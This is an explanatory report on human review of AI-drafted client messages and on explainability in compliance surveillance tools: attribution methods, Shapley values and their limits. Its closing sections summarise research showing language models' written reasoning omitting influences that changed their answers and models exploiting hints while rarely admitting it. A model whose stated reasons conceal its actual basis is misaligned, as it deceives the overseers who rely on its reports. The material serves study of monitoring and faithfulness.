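A reviewer who has read 98 acceptable drafts in a row may no longer be checking carefully by the 99th. Psychologists have studied a similar problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare. In some experiments, miss rates rose from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when researchers changed only how often a target appeared.

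Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the amount of evidence people required before reporting one (their criterion) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests some publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than 1.8.

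The shift toward answering "absent" was larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because a run of correct "absent" answers taught them that targets were rare. Principals seldom get such feedback, which might protect them somewhat. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people moved in the opposite direction and began to count milder cases as part of the rare category. A principal who rarely sees a misleading draft could therefore become more likely to flag harmless ones.

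Another, simpler explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images. They attribute misses of the rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

All of this research uses letters, luggage, medical scans and other images. Reading a paragraph for a misleading implication is a different task, and the effect may not be the same size. Rarity also cannot fully explain the results for the primary care doctors. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing mostly sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, but 4 of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were faulty, while most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis used rates between 2 and 5 percent. If doctors miss this many errors when errors are common, they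 may do worse as models improve and errors become rare.

A reviewer may also choose to check less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, V minutes of checking will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes lost if the error gets out. Checking is worthwhile only if q exceeds q† = κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then κ ln(q/q†).

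In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that goes out is counted as a loss of 600 minutes, which puts the threshold at 0.85 percent. Suppose one draft in ten has an error. A reviewer who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and 0.85 percent of drafts will go out with an error. A reviewer who believes that only one draft in a hundred has an error will check for about 50 seconds, and 8.5 percent of drafts will go out with an error. This second reviewer is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief, and will look efficient to anyone who measures only time.

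Lijo tested AI reviewers that checked AI-drafted briefs against companies' SEC filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The material is close to what securities firms handle, but the result is directly about AI reviewers rather than human ones, and matters most to a firm that uses one model to check another.

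### Aids that researchers have measured

Human review can work well when reviewers have a source to check against. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites figures showing that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The obvious source for a dictated note is what the speaker said, but someone has to supply a source for an AI-written draft.

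In one study, links from claims to their sources greatly improved readers' accuracy. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes an interface that connects phrases in an AI summary of a medical note to the matching passages in the note. Twenty people, mostly patients, answered questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the note or gone beyond it. They got 70 percent of the questions right with links (28 of 40) and 12.5 percent without (5 of 40). They also averaged 1.8 minutes per question with links, compared with 2.9 without. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, so the readers without links had little idea how often they were wrong.

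A compliance reviewer should expect a smaller benefit, because the researchers' questions required readers to resolve a disagreement between summary and note and so directed them to the right subject, whereas nobody tells a principal which sentence to doubt. A link may make a false claim look better supported if the software attaches the claim to the wrong passage. Links from the draft can't show what the draft leaves out, although a reader who starts with the source may notice passages that have no counterpart in the draft, as two participants did.

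People also have to check the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), only 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one. Some of the citations were random, and participants who checked these trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. This is encouraging if firms can get reviewers to check citations.

Links may only reassure reviewers who don't click them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people who work with data rated ten claims about online shopping. Those who saw the analysis behind each claim, either as a series of steps or as computer code, tended to rate the claims as more accurate than those who saw no explanation. All ten claims were correct, so the extra trust was deserved. A draft-review tool also has to lower trust in wrong claims, and this experiment couldn't test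 whether showing the analysis does that.

Adding a second reader has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one image-search study in which a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. An AI second reader can catch many errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could take up much of the time a second reader is supposed to save.

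This pattern suggests how to divide the work between software and human reviewers. Software can check a draft against a list of required disclosures. It is less likely to detect that the Harbor reply omits a withdrawal charge, unless it has the fund's terms and is set up to compare them with the client's question.

Becker and colleagues tested another remedy, planting known targets and telling people afterward whether they found them. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, half or all of which contained a T depending on the group, improved detection in the real trials. Students also searched for about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 before answering that there was no target. Later experiments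 found that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones. A firm that planted only exaggerated return figures in its drafts might therefore teach principals to catch those figures but few other problems.

In image search, showing people which areas they hadn't looked at didn't help, and making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect. Approval software that disables the "approve" button for thirty seconds may do no better. Chen and colleagues point out that to catch omissions, busy clinicians must go beyond the patient's question and apply a checklist unprompted, but they didn't measure whether giving clinicians a checklist helps.

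### How far the results apply to compliance reviewers

Doctors and principals both review fluent drafts under time pressure, and both read many acceptable drafts for every bad one. Omissions should also be hard for principals to notice, because the difficulty comes from the task rather than from anything specific to medicine.

The roles match less well, because a doctor who edits a portal reply also sends it, which makes the doctor more like the adviser than the principal. A regulated firm may therefore have two readers where a clinic has one. The second reader helps if both read independently, but much less if the adviser assumes that compliance will catch any mistakes and the principal assumes that the adviser has checked the figures.

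Principals may be better trained for this kind of review than doctors are. Doctors train mainly to diagnose and treat patients, whereas a principal has to know the rules on communications and should recognize a promise of returns immediately. Expertise did not reliably prevent errors in the image-search studies, but the high failure rate of new firms' filings suggests that experience with the rules matters.

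Incentives are harder to compare. A doctor's mistake may harm a patient within hours. A principal's name stays on the record, but an examiner may not see the message for years, and the client bears most of the loss. In Lijo's model, this makes an escaped error matter less to the reviewer. If the reviewer treats it as equivalent to 60 minutes instead of 600 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and a reviewer who expects one faulty draft in ten will conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. A firm can change this by auditing approvals promptly and discussing the results with the reviewer.

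The errors also differ. Many breaches of the content standards are visible in the wording, and principals probably catch more of these than the doctors caught in the simulation. They are less likely to do better with a wrong yield figure or an unmentioned fee, because they, like the doctors, have to look beyond a draft that seems fine. The 65 percent miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for compliance work, which will probably need separate estimates for different kinds of error.

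A firm could get its own figures by repeating the simulation. It would give each reviewer 18 drafts, four with planted faults of different kinds, and record which faults the reviewer caught and which drafts went through unchanged. At six minutes a draft, this takes less than two hours per reviewer. One reviewer's results would mean little, but results from a team of 20 would show which kinds of fault the firm's reviewers tend to miss.

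## How a message is flagged, and what highlighted words and scores show

A surveillance analyst relies on software not only to select messages but also to point to what might be wrong with them.

Suppose a broker writes to a client on the firm's chat system, "Call my other phone before the numbers come out." The phrase "my other phone" may mean the broker wants to talk on a line the firm doesn't record. "Before the numbers come out" may mean someone plans to trade on a company's results before they are public. Both phrases could also be innocent. The broker's usual phone may be broken, and the client may just want to talk ahead of an earnings report whose date everyone knows.

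### From capture to the review queue

Surveillance begins when software captures messages from email, chat and other channels and copies them into one store. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarizes interviews that Saifr, a vendor in this market, commissioned with executives at 16 financial firms. The largest institutions reported 10 to 20 million messages a day. Chat inflates the count because every press of the enter key creates a message. If the broker pressed enter after "phone", a detector that scores one message at a time would never score the two phrases together.

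Messages on encrypted apps such as Signal are hard to capture, so firms mostly ban the apps for business and rely on staff to obey. If the client does call the other phone, the chat message may be the only trace the firm can search.

Software has to transcribe recorded calls before it can search them. One firm in the survey reached an accuracy of more than 92 percent. If that means the software gets 92 of every 100 words right, and errors are independent, it would get all nine words of the broker's sentence right a little less than half the time. Any highlighting applies to the transcript, so an analyst has to play the recording to check whether the broker said "other phone".

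A filter then discards newsletters, disclaimers and other bulk text. Behavox (2024), a surveillance vendor, told the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission that it generally chose transparent models for this step and could accept slightly weaker performance, because a filter that misses spam only adds a false alert. It is worse if the filter misclassifies a broker's message as boilerplate, because then no detector scores the message and no analyst receives a flag or an explanation.

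Detectors then scan the remaining messages and send some to the review queue. One large firm in A-Team Insight's survey scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and flagged roughly 5,500 of them, or 0.1 percent. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take 23 analysts a full working day. Firms in the survey said more than 90 percent of alerts were false alarms, so analysts mostly use explanations to decide that a message is harmless.

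### What each detector can show

Firms often run several kinds of detector together. For the broker's message, an analyst might see any of the following.

| Detector | What appears beside the message | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "other phone", with the name of a rule | The phrase is in the message and set off the rule |
| Trained classifier | "Possible off-channel contact: 0.91" | The score passed the firm's threshold |
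| Trained classifier with highlighting | The same score, with "my other phone" in dark yellow and "before the numbers come out" in pale yellow | Very little without knowing how the software chose the colors |
| Language model with a written policy | "The sender asks the client to use a different phone ahead of an announcement." | The model produced this sentence along with the flag |

A word list can include conditions as well as words. In an example from Behavox's letter, a rule flags a message when a term such as "spoof" appears within two words of a term such as "bids". (Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders.) The rule matches "Those are spoof bids" but misses "Those are fake bids". The matched words fully explain the flag because the match is the only reason for it, and anyone can confirm the match by reading the message. This is true even when the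 rule is a bad one. A rule for "other phone" would flag "My other phone has a better camera", and the highlighted words would correctly show why.

A trained classifier learns from messages that people have already labeled, and gives each new message a score, here between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives the broker's message 0.91 and the firm flags everything at 0.80 or above. The score shows how strongly the model associates the message with a type of misconduct, but not which words produced the score. It can be read as a 91 percent chance of a violation only if someone has checked a large number of messages with similar scores and found that about 91 in 100 were violations. The threshold is also a choice, and a message at 0.81 reaches an analyst while one at 0.79 does not, though the two are hardly different.

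Behavox argued in 2024 that a classifier's training data replace the word list, so anyone who understands the examples will understand what the model flags. Smarsh, another vendor, describes its models as "fully explainable" and points to documented definitions, thresholds and training data. This documentation can help someone decide whether to buy the tool, but it can't show an analyst why a particular message scored 0.91. That score could depend on whether most of the training examples of evasion mentioned phones, or whether most came from one trading desk with its own slang.

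Products differ in how much they show besides the score. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, a yellow banner above a message shows the condition the message matched, but only for Microsoft's own classifiers and certain types of sensitive information. A separate view highlights keywords, in English only. Microsoft lists highlighting as available for its gifts and entertainment classifier but not for its customer complaints classifier, so an analyst checking a possible complaint has to find the relevant sentence without that help. Microsoft says highlighting can "help direct you to the area of interest" in a long message, but an analyst could easily mistake the highlighted words for the reason the message was flagged.

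A language model can apply a written policy, such as an instruction to flag any attempt to move business onto an unrecorded channel, and then give a reason in ordinary sentences. *Overheard in the industry* (2026), from the vendor Global Relay, promises an explanation that tells compliance teams "exactly why a risk was identified". The company's *AI-enabled communications surveillance* adds that the model's step-by-step reasoning appears beside each alert, and its *AI in Surveillance* says reviewers and regulators can follow that reasoning. Theta Lake, another vendor, recommends that a platform give the explicit rationale and the indicators that triggered the alert. None of this establishes that the written reason reflects how the model reached its decision, rather than just being a plausible explanation.

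Behavox has changed its position most visibly. In 2024 it reported that it had tried two explanation methods, LIME and Anchors, and found that they oversimplified what its models did. It warned that highlighting single words might mislead users, and saw no consensus on a method that worked. Behavox now says on its product page that "Every alert explains itself", and promises a ranked, plain-language list of the signals behind each alert. The company may have solved the problem since 2024, but the page doesn't describe how it ranks the signals. The page also describes an assistant that explains why an alert arose and drafts the reviewer's comment, which the reviewer can edit. Software could therefore write both the reason for a flag and most of the record of a person's response to it.

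Behavox claims that every alert traces to a defined risk, the threshold or class that triggered it, and evidence. A firm can confirm the risk category and threshold in the software's settings, much as it can confirm a matched word. The evidence is harder to confirm, because a sentence can be good evidence of misconduct without having affected the score.

In a May 2026 discussion, Deloitte and Global Relay instead treated explainability as a matter of outcomes, saying that a firm should show that its system finds meaningful risks even if the model's logic isn't fully transparent (Global Relay, *Regulatory Unwrapped*, 2026). That standard is reasonable for the tool as a whole, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether the highlighted phrase is the one to investigate.

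### Dividing a score among phrases

Highlighting often comes from feature attribution, which assigns each word or phrase a share of the model's score. Many methods do this by editing the message and recording how the score changes. Suppose the classifier gives these scores to four versions of the broker's message.

| Version | Score | Flagged at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Call my other phone before the numbers come out | 0.91 | Yes |
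| Call my other phone | 0.86 | Yes |
| Call before the numbers come out | 0.38 | No |
| Call | 0.05 | No |

The simplest method removes one phrase at a time. Removing the phone phrase lowers the score by 0.53 (from 0.91 to 0.38), and removing the timing phrase lowers it by 0.05. These shares add up to only 0.58, although the two phrases together raise the score by 0.86. The method undercounts here because the phrases overlap, so each suspicious phrase adds less when the other is already present. The method can also overcount. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes two features that have an effect only in combination. Removing either one eliminates the entire effect, so each gets full credit and the shares add up to twice the total.

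The Shapley value avoids both problems. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are phrases and the earnings are the score. For each phrase, the method considers every possible set of the other phrases, measures how much the score rises when the phrase joins that set, and takes a weighted average:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

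In this formula, φ(i) is the share of phrase i, n is the number of phrases, and v(S) is the model's score when only the phrases in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of phrases in S. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the phrases could be added to the message.

With two phrases, each weight is one half. The phone phrase can join an empty message, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.86, or it can join the timing phrase, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.91:

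Phone phrase: ½ × (0.86 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.38) = 0.67

Timing phrase: ½ × (0.38 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.86) = 0.19

The shares sum to 0.86, the difference between the scores for the full message (0.91) and for "Call" alone (0.05). The second version in the table also scores 0.86, but this is a coincidence. A tool would highlight "my other phone" in a dark shade and "before the numbers come out" in a pale one.

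Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, argue for using the Shapley value in finance. It is the only method that satisfies four conditions: the shares sum to the total change; phrases with identical effects get identical shares; a phrase with no effect gets zero; and when two scores are added, each phrase's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two. Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase that never lowers the score, whatever else the sentence contains, can't have a negative share. They tested the method on FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored about 0.94, and "strong" received a share of 0.95.

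Chen and Guo argue that an attribution method that behaves properly where the right answer is known deserves more trust where it isn't. The proof supports this because it starts from what the model does. The "strong" example supports it less well because it shows only that the attribution is plausible, meaning that it matches what a financially literate reader expects, but a surveillance team most needs help when the model has done something no reader would expect.

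SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, estimates Shapley values for models with many features. LIME, the other common choice, also scores edited copies of a message. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and reports the weights. On the four versions above, a fit that treats all copies equally gives 0.67 and 0.19, the same as the Shapley values. The more influence LIME gives to close copies, the nearer its weights get to 0.53 and 0.05. The two methods can therefore give different values for this message even when both are calculated correctly.

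### What the shares leave out

An analyst looking at the two shades of yellow will probably want to know whether the software would have flagged the message without one of the phrases. The Shapley values provide only part of the answer. Comparing the firm's classifier with a hypothetical second one shows why.

| Version | Firm's classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both phrases | 0.91 | 0.91 |
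| Phone phrase only | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Timing phrase only | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Neither phrase | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value, phone phrase | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shapley value, timing phrase | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Both classifiers give the full message the same score and each phrase the same share, so the analyst's screen would look identical with either one. But if the broker had left out the timing phrase, the firm's classifier would still have flagged the message, at 0.86, while the second would not have, at 0.72.

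With two phrases, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their single-phrase scores, here 0.48. Since no score can exceed 1, the timing phrase alone can score at most 0.52, well below the threshold. An analyst who knew this could conclude that the flag needed the phone phrase. The Shapley values don't show whether it also needed the timing phrase, because averaging removes the details needed to determine that.

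Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares sum to the total change, and linear, meaning that when features don't interact, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a blank starting point to the real text and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way.

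The theorem concerns a user who looks at an attribution and tries to decide which of two behaviors the model has, for instance whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing one behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognizing the other. For any rule the user might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

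Guessing by coin flip, without the attribution, gets 50 percent for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the example but receive the same attribution. Such pairs exist because a complete method's attribution also depends on the model's behavior at the comparison point, far from the example, and a flexible model can change there without changing near the example.

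The theorem requires a rich class of models, such as neural networks, and features that vary continuously, such as income in a loan application. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. A phrase that is either present or absent in a message has only two values, and the two-phrase example shows that an attribution can carry some information in that case. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how often a firm will encounter one.

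Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several datasets and tested whether attributions could predict how a model responds when a feature changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and simpler methods did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The tests didn't include text, so the results are a reason to doubt the highlighting in messages, but they don't show how often it is wrong.

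They advised defining the question and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. This suits the broker's message well because the software that calculated 0.67 and 0.19 had already scored the message without the timing phrase. It could have shown the analyst that the message would still score 0.86.

### Removed, compared with what?

Every attribution compares the message with a baseline, which is some other text without the phrase. Deleting "my other phone" happens to leave a normal English sentence, but the software could also replace the phrase. Suppose it substitutes "my office line", which the firm records, and the classifier scores that version 0.20 with the timing phrase and 0.03 without it. The Shapley value of the phone phrase rises from 0.67 to 0.77, and that of the timing phrase falls from 0.19 to 0.11. Both sets of values are correct, but the first compares the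 broker's other phone with no phone at all, while the second compares it with a recorded one, which is arguably the comparison a compliance team cares about.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They propose that researchers report the baseline and other choices along with any heatmap. Surveillance vendors could do the same with a single line under the highlighted text, such as "compared with the same message without this phrase".

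Researchers disagree about the best way to blank out a word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (August 2026) acknowledges that every technique has weaknesses, but favors replacing the word with a placeholder called a mask token, which it says removes the word's meaning without introducing artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports masks only for models that trained on them. Models that generate text one word at a time, as most chatbots do, have no learned representation of a missing word, so a blank is a strange input that can change the score for reasons unrelated to the phrase it replaced.

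This makes the choice of detector important. Behavox's 2024 classifiers used a type of model that learns by filling in masked words, so masked text at least resembles its training data. A generative model that applies a written policy usually isn't trained this way. The baseline can also affect comparisons between attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, for image models, that changing the baseline in a standard test changes which method scores best. A vendor's claim that its method won a benchmark is therefore hard to assess without knowing which baseline the test used.

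The software also has to decide what counts as one feature. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that methods commonly treat each word separately, which is slow for long texts and misses meanings that several words create together. For example, "other" and "phone" are ordinary words on their own. In a 2024 example from Behavox, "Fill me before the client" asks for the speaker's own order to go ahead of a client's, which may be front-running, whereas "Fill the client before me" is proper conduct. The two sentences contain the same five words, and a tool might highlight "fill", "before" and "client" in both. Treating phrases as features would help here, but someone has to choose the phrases, and that choice may decide the result.

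Smaller features also require more computation. Two phrases require four scores, the nine separate words of the broker's message require 512, and a thirty-word message requires more than a billion. Tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of edited versions or take shortcuts. Naudot and colleagues analyze a shortcut that moves a small window along the text and calculates Shapley values only within it. This requires much less computation, but the shares no longer have to sum to the total, and two features with identical effects can receive different shares.

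### When methods disagree

These choices matter more because attribution methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a model that sorted news stories by topic. For most pairs of methods, less than one in ten of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both lists.

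That test is strict, because two lists with the same words in a slightly different order can fail it. A looser measure, the share of top words that appear in both lists in any order, reached 0.61 for one pair of closely related methods, so about four of the 11 words differed even there. Modern language models have replaced the type of model tested, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest.

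The data scientists had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses in a follow-up study, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do. A surveillance tool normally displays only one method's result, so an analyst has no sign that other methods disagree with it.

More recent work suggests that some of it comes from biases in the methods themselves. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. The strings contained nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. Over many strings, an unbiased explanation should therefore favor no position or symbol. But all six attribution methods produced patterns that random noise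 couldn't explain. On ModernBERT, a simple gradient method strongly favored the beginning of the text, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favored periods over commas.

Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers, since a model that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to some positions than to others. But different methods showed different preferences on the same trained model, so the model can't be the only source. If a surveillance tool keeps highlighting the opening words of emails, the firm should consider whether its attribution method would highlight the opening words of any text.

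*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) raises a similar concern. It compared SHAP values for 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, with what happened when researchers changed those features directly. The SHAP values had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects but almost none (−0.05) with their direction, so they were no useful guide to whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, at 0.41. SHAP may do better on the words in a message, which aren't internal features, but the result shows that a method's theoretical guarantees don't ensure that it predicts the effect of an actual change.

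Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of these pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different. Both attributions may be right, since two models can reach the same answer using different features. A firm could see this when its vendor updates the classifier. The new version might flag the same messages in tests but highlight different words, so that analysts' experience with the old highlights no longer helps.

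### Attribution for models that write

A classifier turns a message into one number, whereas a generative model produces a sequence of words, which may include several sentences of reasoning before "flag" or "no flag". Anyone explaining a generative model's result must first decide which part of that sequence to explain.

Each word that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an attribution can assign credit to the model's own earlier words. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the short answers that one model gave to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. The question had also shaped those earlier words, so its lower share doesn't mean that the question hardly mattered.

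A surveillance model might write, "The sender wants to move to an unrecorded line, so this message should be flagged." An attribution for the word "flagged" might then give most of the weight to "unrecorded line", a phrase the model wrote and the broker didn't. This would show the analyst that the model's conclusion followed from its own summary, but not which of the broker's words led to that summary.

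One solution is to hold the model's written response fixed and give credit only to words in the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this for models that reason before answering. It masks words in the prompt, measures how much less likely the stored response becomes, and divides the difference among those words. For the broker's message, this would show how strongly "my other phone" supports the reasoning the model wrote. But without that phrase, the model might have written different reasoning and still flagged the message because of the timing phrase. Nguyen treats whether it would have done so as a separate question, which can be tested by deleting the phrase and having the model answer again from the beginning.

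Many generative models choose their words partly at random, so running one again on identical text can give a different answer. Naudot and colleagues show that Shapley values are then no longer guaranteed to sum to the total change. They fix this by storing the model's first answer for each edited version and reusing it whenever the calculation needs that version. This restores the correct sum, but each stored answer is still a single random draw. If the model flags "Call before the numbers come out" on three runs in ten, the attribution will depend on which run the software stored, and an analyst who opens the same alert after a recalculation could find different words highlighted.

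## Whether a language model's written reasons match its actual basis

Some surveillance tools explain a flag to the analyst in a sentence instead of highlighting words. Suppose a firm's classifier flags a broker's message, "Call my other phone before the numbers come out", and a language model then supplies this reason: "The sender may be planning to share inside information ahead of an earnings release." A compliance officer might have written the same reason, but it leaves out the phrase the flag depended on, "Call my other phone". The classifier would not have flagged the message without that phrase, and would still have flagged it without "before the numbers come out".

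What such a sentence can reflect depends partly on how the software produced it.

### Before the verdict, after it, or from another model

If a tool has a language model reason before giving a verdict, the reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can influence the verdict. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, expresses this as a product of two probabilities. For a message under surveillance, the product is

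P(reasoning, verdict | message) = P(reasoning | message) × P(verdict | message, reasoning).

The last factor depends on the message as well as the reasoning. A model can write three sentences about inside information and still flag the message because of the phone phrase, which remains in its input. Putting the reasoning before the verdict allows the reasoning to affect the verdict but doesn't ensure that it does.

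If the tool asks for the verdict first, the product becomes

P(verdict | message) × P(reason | message, verdict).

When a model gives its verdict before its reason, the reason can't have affected the verdict. The reason may still be accurate, since the same model is reading the same message and may respond to the same phrases. But the model's input now includes the word "flag", so it will probably write a case for flagging.

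In a third arrangement, one system makes the decision and another writes the reason. A vendor might do this to add written explanations to a classifier that produces only a score. The writing model receives the message and the decision but none of the classifier's calculations, so its stated reason is a guess. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar setup by giving models a fixed decision and asking only for a justification. The quality of the justifications varied with the demographic group of the person concerned. In a review queue, two advisers who wrote the same words could therefore receive the same score, but one write-up could be more convincing than the other.

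Whether a model gives its reason before or after its verdict can also change the verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gave models dilemmas about whom to save. Models that reasoned first appealed more to duties and rules, while models that decided first and explained afterward appealed more to consequences. The models that reasoned first also scored higher on a measure of saving the group over the individual (0.79, compared with 0.64). A vendor that moves the reason from before the verdict to after it has changed the detector, so earlier test results may no longer apply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which asking for explanations made a model's answers less accurate.

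### Reasoning that follows a settled answer

A model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. They tried to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They scored the prediction method by the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

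The method scored about 0.99 or higher when the models judged whether behavior was socially acceptable or whether a sentence contained an anachronism. On logical deduction it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on deduction, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most a fifth of the answers. They also pushed the models' internal activity toward the opposite answer while the models wrote. The answers often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about sports implausible. After the push, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Anyone reading only the text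 would have blamed the mistake on a false belief about Messi rather than on the researchers' intervention.

Flagging a message for a familiar phrase is probably more like judging social acceptability than deduction, so a surveillance model may often reach its verdict early. But the models tested are small and old by current standards, and the same push had little effect on a model trained to reason at length. A model that settles early on "flag" because of the phone phrase can also cite that phrase in its reasoning, so an early verdict doesn't make the reasoning false.

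### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't affect its answer. If the addition changes the answer but the reasons don't mention it, they leave out part of the answer's actual basis.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* reports that in another test by Turpin and colleagues, models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because companies have since trained models to write long reasoning before they answer.

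In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two such reasoning models by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed an answer. Young gives acknowledgement rates as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25 percent as a low for some types of hint, so it may not be an average. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an analyst can't rely on length as a sign of completeness. In another part of the study, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

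Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored the answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a separate AI model judged whether the first model's reasoning openly relied on the hint.

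The text hints produced 10,276 switches, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. By type of hint, the rate was 35.5 percent for hints about the model's own earlier answer, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion, and 79.4 percent for an answer key obtained without authorization.

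These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and score the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent in this experiment, nearly double its earlier result, and Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain part of the difference. A few switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. The experiment therefore can't provide an error rate for surveillance alerts, but it does show that reasoning in fairly recent models can omit an influence strong enough to change the answer.

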